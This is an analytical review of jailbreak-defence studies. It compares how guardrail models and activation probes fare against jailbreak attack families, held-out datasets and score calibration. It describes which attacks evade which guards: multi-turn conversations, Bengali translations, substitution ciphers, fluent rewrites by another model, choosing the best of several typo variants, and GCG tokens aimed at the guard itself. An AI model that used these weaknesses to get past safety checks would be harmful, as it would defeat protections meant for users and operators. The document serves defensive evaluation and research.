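In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks against five defences, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Two of the defences, Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard, are guardrails. Hidden State Guard is a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as the model processes the prompt. Of the other three defences, SelfReminder adds a safety reminder to the target model's instructions, Aligner rewrites the model's answers, and CircuitBreaker retrains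 the model.

For each defence, they report the relative cut in the attack success rate (ASR), which they call the defence success rate (DSR):

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{no defence}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{defence}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{no defence}}}$$

DSR gives a guard no credit for blocking attacks the target model would have refused anyway, so Llama Guard's DSR on Wang and colleagues' Bengali prompts would be zero.

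Halving an ASR of 68% leaves far more successful attacks than halving one of 11%, so the table below shows the relative cuts converted back into ASRs, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the target model.

| Attack | What happens to the request | No guard | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Put in a template with optimised text | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| ActorBreaker | Spread over several turns | 68% | 33% | 37% |
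| ReNeLLM | Reworded and nested in another task | 66% | 48% | 0% |
| CodeAttacker | Put inside a programming task | 58% | 4% | 0% |
| MultiJail | Translated | 47% | 13% | 24% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Rewritten with a library of strategies | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| PAP | Rewritten as a persuasive appeal | 39% | 25% | 0% |
| PAIR | Rewritten in the light of the model's replies | 37% | 37% | 1% |
| GPTFuzzer | Put in altered versions of human templates | 23% | 1% | 0% |
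| CipherChat | Encoded | 21% | 16% | 0% |
| Flip | Reversed | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| DrAttack | Split into parts | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | Randomly altered over many tries | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | | 42% | 17% | 5% |

Hidden State Guard reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% or less for 11 of the 13 attacks but failed against the other two. (The paper's text gives the count as nine of eleven, but its results table lists 13 attacks.) With Mistral-7B as the target, the mean ASR was 62% with no guard, 21% with Llama Guard and 7% with Hidden State Guard. Hidden State Guard failed against the same two attacks on this model.

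Llama Guard did far better in Xu and colleagues' tests than in Wang and colleagues', where it screened prompts for the same target model and barely changed the mean attack success rate. The different attacks probably explain much of the gap, but the guards may also have differed. Xu and colleagues cite the original Llama Guard, which has 6.7 billion parameters, but the memory use they report, about 15,300 megabytes, fits a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Llama Guard 2 and the main version of Llama Guard 3 are that size.

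So one study's figure for "Llama Guard" poorly predicts another's. In both studies, though, the guard's performance varies greatly by attack.

### Conversations over several turns

Multi-turn attacks are the most consistent weakness across the two studies. None of the five defences cut ActorBreaker's success by more than 65% on either target model. The defences that worked better on one model were also much less effective on the other. Aligner cut ActorBreaker's success by 65% on Mistral but by 2% on Llama-3-8B, while SelfReminder cut it by 15% on Mistral and 62% on Llama-3-8B.

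Xu and colleagues suggest that safety training covers multi-turn conversations poorly because most of its examples are short, single-turn exchanges. Their explanation concerns target models, but it probably applies to many guards too. For example, Llama Guard's original training prompts were all the opening messages of conversations. A guard that scores messages one at a time may also miss a multi-turn attack because each message can be harmless by itself.

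Newer target models still had this weakness. LLM-Adaptive attacks succeeded 0% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini and 5% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while ActorBreaker succeeded 53% and 35.5% of the time. Both models are well over a year old, and current ones may do better. Still, the comparison suggests that progress against optimised text is weak evidence of progress against conversational attacks.

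### Other languages and ciphers

Hidden State Guard was also weak against translation attacks. On Mistral, it reduced MultiJail's ASR only from 48% to 38%, while Llama Guard reduced it to 6%. One possible reason, which Xu and colleagues did not test, is that a model with little safety training in a language may not represent harmful requests in that language as harmful, leaving a classifier of its activations with less to detect.

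Llama Guard did well on translated requests, but it let through 95.2% of Bengali prompts in Wang and colleagues' tests. The choice of languages or the version of the guard could explain the difference. Operators who serve speakers of several languages would need to test the guard in each language.

Ciphers defeat guards more thoroughly, at least when the encoded request stands alone. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 13 guard models and two versions of a general-purpose Mistral model prompted to act as a moderator. Most of the guards missed very few of the 100 plainly unsafe prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. But when the researchers encoded these prompts with three well-known substitution codes, they reliably got past all 15 models.

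The guards apparently could not decipher the codes, although many general-purpose models can. Bassani and Sanchez think the guards are unlikely to have seen any ciphers in training, since most of their training sets derive from the same collection of human conversations. Such an encoding works whenever the target model can decode it and the guard cannot, so a small guard is especially vulnerable when the target model is much more capable.

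Hidden State Guard stopped every CipherChat attack. Llama Guard cut CipherChat's success rate by 90% on Mistral but only 22% on Llama-3-8B. CipherChat surrounds the encoded request with instructions for talking in code, and a guard may react to those instructions even if it cannot decode the request. CipherChat's success also depends on the target model, since without a guard it succeeded 68% of the time on Mistral but only 20.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

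### Requests rewritten by a language model

In the 2026 study, Llama Guard cut the success of five attacks (LLM-Adaptive, CodeAttacker, GPTFuzzer, Flip and Best-of-N) by at least 93% on both target models. All five leave something conspicuous in the prompt, such as a template, code or scrambled text. Llama Guard did much worse when another language model had rewritten the request as fluent prose. It did not reduce the success of PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama-3-8B, and reduced it by 25% and 31% respectively on Mistral. It reduced PAP's success by about a third on each model.

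One would expect this result from a guard that reacts to surface wording, but the attack procedure may also have contributed. In Xu and colleagues' framework, an attacker can revise a prompt after seeing how the defended system responds. If Llama Guard was tested this way, PAIR could have kept rewriting each request until a version passed, which would partly explain why the guard did not reduce PAIR's successes. Hidden State Guard nevertheless prevented 97% of PAIR's successes on the same model.

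How easily an attack is detected also depends on the guardrail. Llama Guard stopped all the LLM-Adaptive attacks that would have succeeded on Llama-3-8B. What appears to be the same attack, which Tehabsim and colleagues call SAA, almost always evaded the detector MTK on Llama-3 after a threshold reset.

### Catching attacks by flagging anything unusual

A guard that blocked every text would resist every attack family, so a high detection rate means little without a false positive rate. Xu and colleagues tested whether the defended models stayed useful by asking them questions about arithmetic, calculus, probability, logic and American football. Hidden State Guard caused little or no loss of accuracy. But these questions look nothing like jailbreaks, so a guard that had learned to flag any elaborate or oddly formatted prompt would also pass this test, even though it would block harmless role-play,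 programming and word puzzles.

When Xu and colleagues plotted a model's internal activations in a late layer, harmless prompts formed a tight cluster and jailbreaks from all the attacks lay well outside it. They consider this a promising basis for detection, and it may be. But the jailbreaks were both harmful and strange, so the plot doesn't show which property set them apart from the harmless prompts. A fairer test would include harmless requests put through the same 13 transformations.

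Bassani and Sanchez ran a test of this kind with typos and with camouflage, which disguises keywords, such as by removing vowels or putting spaces between letters. IBM's Granite Guardian models missed almost none of the unsafe prompts altered in these ways, but they often raised false alarms on 100 harmless prompts with the same alterations. For camouflage, Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite models had learned to treat the alteration itself as a sign of danger. Ordinary users have no reason to camouflage a harmless question, but they often make typos, so false alarms on typos are more likely to affect them.

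Typos did not make any of the other guards more likely to flag harmless prompts, but they made all of them miss more unsafe ones. No guard in this experiment resisted typos without also flagging more harmless prompts.

### An earlier benchmark from IBM

An earlier benchmark had found large differences between attack styles. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) compared 15 defences on two collections of prompts: a main one with 1,844 attacks and 9,543 harmless prompts, and a separate one with 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts. They trained several simple classifiers themselves, using data from the main collection's sources but none from the separate collection's.

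The table covers nine of the defences. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Zizzo and colleagues report.

| Defence | Attacks caught, main collection | Attacks caught, separate collection | Harmless prompts blocked, separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| DeBERTa, trained by IBM | 96.3% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
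| GPT-2, trained by IBM | 85.9% | 75.5% | 1.2% |
| Random forest, trained by IBM | 61.8% | 39.6% | under 0.1% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 21.7% | 55.1% | 1.5% |
| NeMo-style policy check | 84.7% | 51.9% | about 62% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 17.1% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 9.1% | 0.3% | 14.6% |

The perplexity filter is an extreme case of a defence built for one attack family. It blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which should catch the unreadable strings that GCG produces. In the separate collection, which contained no GCG attacks, it caught one of 376 attacks and blocked about one in seven harmless prompts.

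The NeMo-style check uses a language model to judge whether a prompt complies with a written policy. It had an 84.7% detection rate on the main collection, but it also blocked over a third of the harmless prompts there and most of those in the separate collection.

ProtectAI-v2 caught far more of the attacks in the separate collection than in the main one. Many attacks in the separate collection were role-play jailbreaks that people had shared online, and ProtectAI-v2 also did well on role-play in Biswas's tests. Its developers trained it to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, but much of the main collection consists of plain harmful requests, which are less like what it was trained to detect. So guards differ partly because their developers wanted them to catch different things.

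Granite Guardian caught the most attacks in the separate collection. IBM's DeBERTa classifier caught nearly as many, blocked fewer harmless prompts, and took about 0.02 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.95 for Granite Guardian. Zizzo and colleagues conclude from differences like these that no single guardrail suits every operator.

They leave open why such simple classifiers did so well. Public datasets may already represent the range of jailbreaks, in which case simple classifiers are good enough, or the datasets may be too narrow to reveal the advantages of larger guards. Later studies support the second explanation. None of the benchmark's attack collections consists of translated requests or multi-turn attacks, the two kinds that later defeated otherwise strong guardrails. It is unclear whether larger guards do better on such attacks, and GuardReasoner's 96.0% pass rate on X-Teaming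 suggests they may not.

### What an average hides

Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by a composite of security, cost and usability, and Prompt Guard comes first. Its mean pass rate of 59.7% obscures its perfect record on manual jailbreaks and its complete failure on Bengali prompts.

The mean also depends on which attacks the researchers included. If the nine attacks count equally, replacing the Bengali prompts with another set of manual templates that Prompt Guard blocks would lower its mean to 48.6%, with no change in the guard. Overall accuracy has the same limitation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 21 categories of attack. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3%, but an operator cannot tell from that number which categories get through.

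Against a determined attacker, the highest pass rate among the attacks they can use is a better guide than the average. Someone who learns that Prompt Guard passes Bengali prompts can send nothing else, so the relevant pass rate is 100%. Averages are more useful for comparing guards against users who copy whatever jailbreak they find online.

Bassani and Sanchez's test with typos shows how much an attacker gains by being able to choose between variants of a prompt. They made five versions of each unsafe prompt, each with a different kind of typo in its keywords. The table gives the share of prompts that got past each guard when they were unaltered, when they all had the same kind of typo, and when the attacker used whichever version worked best for each prompt.

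| Guard | Unaltered | One kind of typo | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 1–4% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 6–13% | 20% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0% | 1–16% | 24% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 15–34% | 47% |
| Llama Guard | 14% | 16–34% | 48% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 34–43% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 17–33% | 50% |

Llama Guard 3 missed at most 13% of prompts under any one of five trivial alterations, but 20% when the attacker could choose among them. With the original Llama Guard, this choice helped the attacker less than it could have, because the same prompts tended to get through repeatedly while others stayed blocked. 48% of prompts got through in at least one version, compared with the roughly 79% expected if each kind of typo had fooled the classifier independently of the others.

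Attacks are more effective when they target the guard itself. The optimised text in most jailbreak tests comes from a search against the target model that doesn't optimise for getting past a guard. Bassani and Sanchez ran GCG against the guard models instead, and a single added token fooled them 44.5% of the time on average. Fixed test sets therefore understate what attackers can achieve when they adapt to the guard. This applies to Hidden State Guard too, and Xu and colleagues say that defences of its kind still need testing against attackers who target a model's internal activations.

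## Do guards recognise attacks unlike their training data?

Guards often miss attacks unlike those in their training data, and ordinary test scores don't reflect this. In one study, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset not used in its training. In another, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of harmful prompts from public collections but only about 29% of newly written ones, though some of the new prompts may have been wrongly labelled harmful. However, a detector built for one narrow kind of attack caught almost every example from families left out of its training.

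### What a random split leaves in the training data

Researchers usually combine several datasets, shuffle the texts, train on most of them and test on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation they train and test five times, so that each text is tested once. The guard has not seen the test texts, but for nearly every one, the training data contains similar texts written by the same people or produced from the same template.

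A random train-test split therefore rewards guards that learn shortcuts. If all the attacks in a collection are role-play prompts and all the harmless texts are business emails, a guard that has learned only to tell role-play from email will get a perfect test score but let through an attack written as an email.

A stricter approach keeps near-copies in the same fold. In *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) group two prompts if their sets of five-character sequences overlap by at least 80%. The detector then can't train on a lightly edited copy of a test prompt, but it still trains on other prompts from the same dataset unless the whole dataset is held out. On random splits, their detector had an F1 of 98.5% to 98.7%. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4%, because about 73% of the prompts are attacks. When whole datasets were held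 out, the detector's F1 on one role-play benchmark was well below its average across held-out datasets.

Different datasets can contain the same family of attacks, so a guard may have been trained on that family even if it wasn't trained on the test dataset. Testing a guard on an unfamiliar family requires excluding every dataset that contains the family from its training data.

### Eighteen datasets, held out one at a time

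*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. The study combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets. The main classifier is a linear probe that reads the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message.

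With five-fold cross-validation, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then trained it on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the chance that a random attack scores below a random harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other models also scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, but their AUROC on left-out datasets was 0.920 (Gemma-3-27B), 0.845 (Qwen-3.5-4B) and 0.829 (Qwen-3.5-2B).

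Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so accuracy can be compared by dataset. The third column shows the probe's accuracy after training on other examples from the same dataset, and the fourth shows its accuracy after training on no examples from that dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Same dataset in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
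| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The probe's false positive rate on the Enron emails, which are all harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. It did much better on two held-out sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and OpenOrca, where the rates were 0.4% and 2.0%. The training data still contained other sets of ordinary instructions, but probably few harmless emails.

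Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold, which Fomin fixed at 0.5. The best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and using 0.01 for all of them would have raised the overall F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. A new threshold would not have recovered all the lost accuracy, because the AUROC on one held-out set of injections, BIPIA, was only 0.655. The overall AUROC may also slightly exaggerate how much the ranking worsened, because it compares scores from probes trained on different data, and the scales of those scores may differ.

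Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. For plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% when one dataset was held out to 44.6% when the whole category was, so training on one of the two datasets of such requests had improved accuracy on the other. For jailbreaks, accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. This small drop doesn't show that the probe handles unfamiliar jailbreaks well, because its accuracy was already poor and some of the mixed datasets that apparently stayed in training also contain jailbreaks.

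*False Sense of Security* (2025), an earlier study, found even larger drops. Probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar datasets lost 15 to 99 percentage points on others. The largest losses probably come from test sets with only one class, which the probe mistook for the other, because they leave accuracy near zero, far worse than guessing on a balanced set.

### Do dataset shortcuts cause the drop?

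A classifier trained to identify which of Fomin's datasets a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Eleven of the datasets used in the held-out tests contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so identifying one of those datasets also gives the label. But accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture, so single-class datasets are only part of the problem.

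To look for shortcuts inside the probe, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. If a feature detects attacks in general, its weight in the probe should barely change when one dataset leaves the training data. Fomin calls the worst-case ratio the feature's retention:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

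Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature *j* after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset *i*. A feature whose weight drops from 2 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.05, so its usefulness to the probe depended on that dataset.

At a cut-off of 0.5, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44% on Gemma. These percentages depend on the cut-off; on Llama, the share rises from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

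The existence of shortcuts does not prove that they cause the drop, and Fomin does not claim that they do. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features on Llama, the average AUROC on held-out datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

A different experiment suggests that the problem is hard to fix because some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to detect attacks. When Fomin removed the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effects on individual datasets were much larger, with a gain of 21.4 points on one set of injections and a loss of 34.4 on another. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

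David and Fomin (2026) later had more success in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They appended a short instruction to each prompt, asking the model to classify it, and had the probe read the activations after that instruction. On held-out datasets, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose probe already had little room to improve. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". AUROC measures ranking, and David and Fomin do not claim that their method improves calibration.

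### Young's new prompts

Fomin's probes are simple classifiers with known training data, but the training data of finished guard models is often private. Young therefore wrote 145 new prompts and tested ten guard models on these and on 1,300 prompts from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young concludes that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B generalises best, as its accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

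The usual error bars did not indicate this. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy was narrow, at 83.4% to 87.1%, but such intervals assume that future prompts resemble the tested mixture. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise note that their own intervals do not cover unseen jailbreak strategies.

However, the two sets also differ in their proportion of harmless prompts. Young's results by category imply that the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard that passed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, and would appear to generalise badly even though it recognised no attacks in either set.

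The detection rate for harmful prompts alone can be estimated from the paper's other figures. Qwen3Guard's 33.8% accuracy on the new set is 49 correct verdicts out of 145. It therefore caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful prompts (29% to 36%), depending on how many of the ten harmless prompts it judged correctly. It caught about 767 harmful prompts in total, so it caught 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones. The table applies the same calculation to the nine guards for which Young reports both accuracies.

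| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new | Harmless judged correctly, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% | 94.3% |
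| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 95.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

Most of these guards pass around 90% of harmless prompts or more, so their detection rates on new prompts are more likely to be at the low end of the range. If so, Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell from about 91% to 29%. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its detection rate fell only from about 22% to 19%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 135 prompts. Nearly all of its apparent failure to generalise came from the shortage of harmless prompts in the new set.

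The guards with the smallest drops started with lower scores. Granite Guardian 3.2 caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, and it misjudged a third of the harmless ones. Young suggests this guard or Llama Guard 3 1B may suit operators who expect new attacks. Granite Guardian 3.3 seems a better choice on these figures, because it caught almost as many new attacks and judged 88% of harmless prompts correctly.

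Granite Guardian 3.2's results also depend on how Young read its output. The guard was wrong on about 50% of harmful prompts but allowed only 12.5% of them. For the other 38% or so of harmful prompts, it presumably gave no verdict that Young's software could read. In 11.1% of its responses, the guard answered the user instead of classifying the prompt. If an operator blocked every prompt without a readable verdict, this guard might catch as many as 87% of harmful prompts while also blocking about 34% of harmless ones.

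### Are all the new prompts attacks?

Of the 135 new prompts labelled harmful, 47 present the request as research and 28 as business or security work. The guards were wrong on 76.6% of the research prompts and 96.8% of the business ones. Young treats these as disguised attacks, but a reasonable reviewer might allow some of them. One is a request, for a cybersecurity thesis, for an explanation of how ransomware encrypts files and contacts its operators, which is information found in textbooks. Prompts in other categories include a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed.

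The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This shows they applied their definition of harm consistently, but an operator or a guard's developer may define harm differently.

Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard can label such cases "controversial", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines as content whose harmfulness depends on context. Counting "controversial" as safe instead of unsafe raises the 8B model's F1 on OpenAI's moderation set from 68.8% to 81.3%, but lowers it on the Aegis set from 91.4% to 76.0%. Young does not mention this third label when describing the software that read the verdicts, so some of Qwen3Guard's misses may have been "controversial" verdicts counted as safe.

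Debatable labels probably explain only part of the drop. Qwen3Guard missed about 96 of the new harmful prompts. If half of those were acceptable, it would have caught 39 of the remaining 87, which is 45%. For its detection rate to return to 91%, about 92 of the 96 would have to be mislabelled.

### Memorised prompts or unfamiliar ones?

Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts or close copies of them (contamination). An ordinary distribution shift would also explain the result, because the new prompts differ in style and subject from the public ones. Young acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

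Fomin's results show that accuracy can drop sharply without contamination. An audit found no malicious prompts shared between the datasets, and each probe trained without the dataset it was tested on. Accuracy was still up to 25 points lower than on a familiar dataset. Qwen3Guard's detection fell by about 60 points, so contamination may have contributed to that larger drop. Qwen3Guard's training set has over 1.19 million examples, some written by people and some generated, so overlap with public collections is hard to rule out.

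Young's new prompts changed the wording, the style and often the subject together. A better test would change only the wording, using new prompts in the same style and on the same subjects as the public ones. A guard that had memorised the public prompts should do worse on these, while a guard that was only less accurate on unfamiliar styles should do about as well as before.

A sharp drop in a detector's score on a new benchmark is weak evidence of memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI-v2 had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but an F1 of zero on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors, and attributes this to memorisation. Overlap may well explain the perfect score, but the zero has a simpler explanation, since the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain harmful requests, which ProtectAI-v2 was not built to detect. In Fomin's tests, the same detector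 caught none of the plain harmful requests but 73.6% of the jailbreaks.

### A detector that did generalise

Many applications give their language model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and attackers try to make the model reveal them. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built AdvGuard to detect these attempts. A small classifier first scores each query by itself. AdvGuard then links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. When a group of at least 30 linked queries has an unusually high total similarity, a neural network classifies the group as an attack or not.

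Nayan and colleagues trained that network on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. It caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false positives.

The network's input probably explains much of this success. It contains only the strength of the links and the way they connect, not the queries' wording, so an attack with new wording can produce the same input as an old one. The four attack methods all have the same goal, and the tests gave the network many related attempts from each, so an unfamiliar family changed the text far more than the pattern of links.

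Harmful requests in general have no such pattern. They range from weapons to fraud, they may need only one message, and whether a request is acceptable can depend on an operator's policy. A guard has to judge the meaning of the text, which a jailbreak disguises. AdvGuard has the same difficulty with single queries. In tests within ordinary conversations, its first stage alone caught 69% of attacks, and adding the analysis of links raised this to 100%.

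However, a narrow task does not guarantee generalisation. InjecAgent, one of Fomin's datasets, contains only one kind of attack, in which instructions are hidden in the output of software tools. When this dataset was left out of the training data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, but the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

AdvGuard's near-perfect result also comes from favourable conditions. On more realistic streams of mixed queries, its false positive rate reached 3.4%. Some of the attacks search for a good query by testing candidates on the attacker's own copy of a model, and Nayan and colleagues sent every query from that search to the protected system. A real attacker could send only the best few, which would be too few to form a group. The researchers acknowledge that short sessions, varied wording and several accounts could help an attacker avoid detection.

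They suggest that the same approach could detect people searching for new jailbreaks. That seems plausible for automated attacks that send many versions of one request to the target model. The approach would not help against someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a website and sends it once.

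## Can the scores be corrected, or the shift detected?

Rescaling a guard's scores can lower its calibration error on jailbreaks, but it does not help the guard tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. An operator can also watch the scores for sudden changes, but this misses jailbreaks that score like harmless prompts. Some newer guards are better calibrated on ordinary text, but their developers have not reported calibration on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

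### Three corrections

Liu and colleagues tested three corrections that leave the guard unchanged. All three work on *g*, the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits.

Temperature scaling divides the gap by a positive number *T*, the temperature, before computing the score:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

The operator tries different temperatures on a set of labelled texts and keeps the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on the 450 prompts in XSTest and used it on all the other datasets, because most of those had no labelled texts to spare.

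Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. It gives the guard a blank message, treats any preference for one label as bias, and divides that preference out:

$$p'_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}/b_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{unsafe}}/b_{\text{unsafe}} + p_{\text{safe}}/b_{\text{safe}}}$$

Here $b_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $b_{\text{safe}}$ are the guard's probabilities for the blank message. A text with the same score as the blank message gets a corrected score of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, the correction therefore gives the same verdicts as moving the threshold to the blank message's score.

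Batch calibration uses the same formula, but $b$ is the guard's average probability over a batch of unlabelled texts. A text with the batch's average score therefore gets a corrected score of 0.5. This is reasonable if about half of the texts are harmful. If they are all harmful, the guard will pass those that score below average, even if their original scores are high.

None of the three changes the order of the scores within a test set, so they matter only to operators who keep a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 or who want to read the scores as probabilities.

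### Results on jailbreak prompts

The table gives each guard's ECE on the HarmBench jailbreak prompts. The last column gives the threshold on the original scores that produces the same verdicts as contextual calibration with a cut-off of 0.5. The means are calculated from the rows because the averages printed in the paper do not match the rows.

| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | Threshold equivalent to contextual calibration |
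|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% | 65.8% | 0.245 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% | 61.2% | 0.011 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% | 50.7% | 0.095 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% | 52.2% | 0.706 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% | 56.6% | 0.469 |
| WildGuard | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% | 38.6% | 0.005 |
| Mean | 50.8% | 49.1% | 43.9% | 54.2% | |

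Temperature scaling made little difference to any of the six guards, and batch calibration made five of them worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that batch calibration misestimates bias when a test set has an unusual share of harmful texts, as this one almost certainly does.

Contextual calibration helped most, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts. But judging by the last column, the gains may come from lowering the threshold, which always looks like an improvement on an all-harmful set. The ECE fell for the five guards whose threshold the correction lowered, and rose by 14 points for Aegis-Guard Defensive, whose threshold it raised.

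Contextual calibration can also make a guard's scores less reliable, as it did with WildGuard. WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 199 for every text. On HarmBench's plain requests, all of them harmful, this cut WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation set, where 69% of the prompts are harmless, it raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%, which suggests that the corrected guard blocked most of the harmless prompts. Over the seven ordinary prompt sets, contextual calibration slightly lowered the average ECE of the other five guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

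The corrected figures also cast doubt on whether WildGuard was mostly underconfident on jailbreaks. That inference relied on its F1 of 92.8%, which means WildGuard caught about 87% of the prompts if all of them are harmful. Contextual calibration would raise the score of each caught prompt above 0.995, so the corrected ECE could not exceed about 14%, yet it was 26.2%. Either some of the prompts are labeled harmless, or the F1 and the ECE come from different sets of verdicts. In the second case, WildGuard may have been overconfident.

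For responses to jailbreaks, temperature scaling worked better on some guards, cutting Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.8% to 8.8% and Llama Guard 2's from 24.4% to 13.7%. Across nine guards, it lowered the average ECE only from 20.3% to 18.1%. Batch calibration lowered the average about as much, to 17.9%, while contextual calibration raised it to 24.6%.

### What a temperature can and cannot change

For the guard that passes 60 of 100 jailbreaks at a score of 0.03 and blocks 40 at 0.97, a temperature of 5 reduces the confidence from 0.97 to 0.67 and the ECE from 0.57 to 0.27. The 60 missed jailbreaks still pass, because their scores rise only to 0.33. No temperature can move a score across the 0.5 threshold, because dividing the logit gap by a positive number never changes its sign. Temperature scaling also can't bring the ECE below 0.10, the minimum for a guard that is right 40% of the time.

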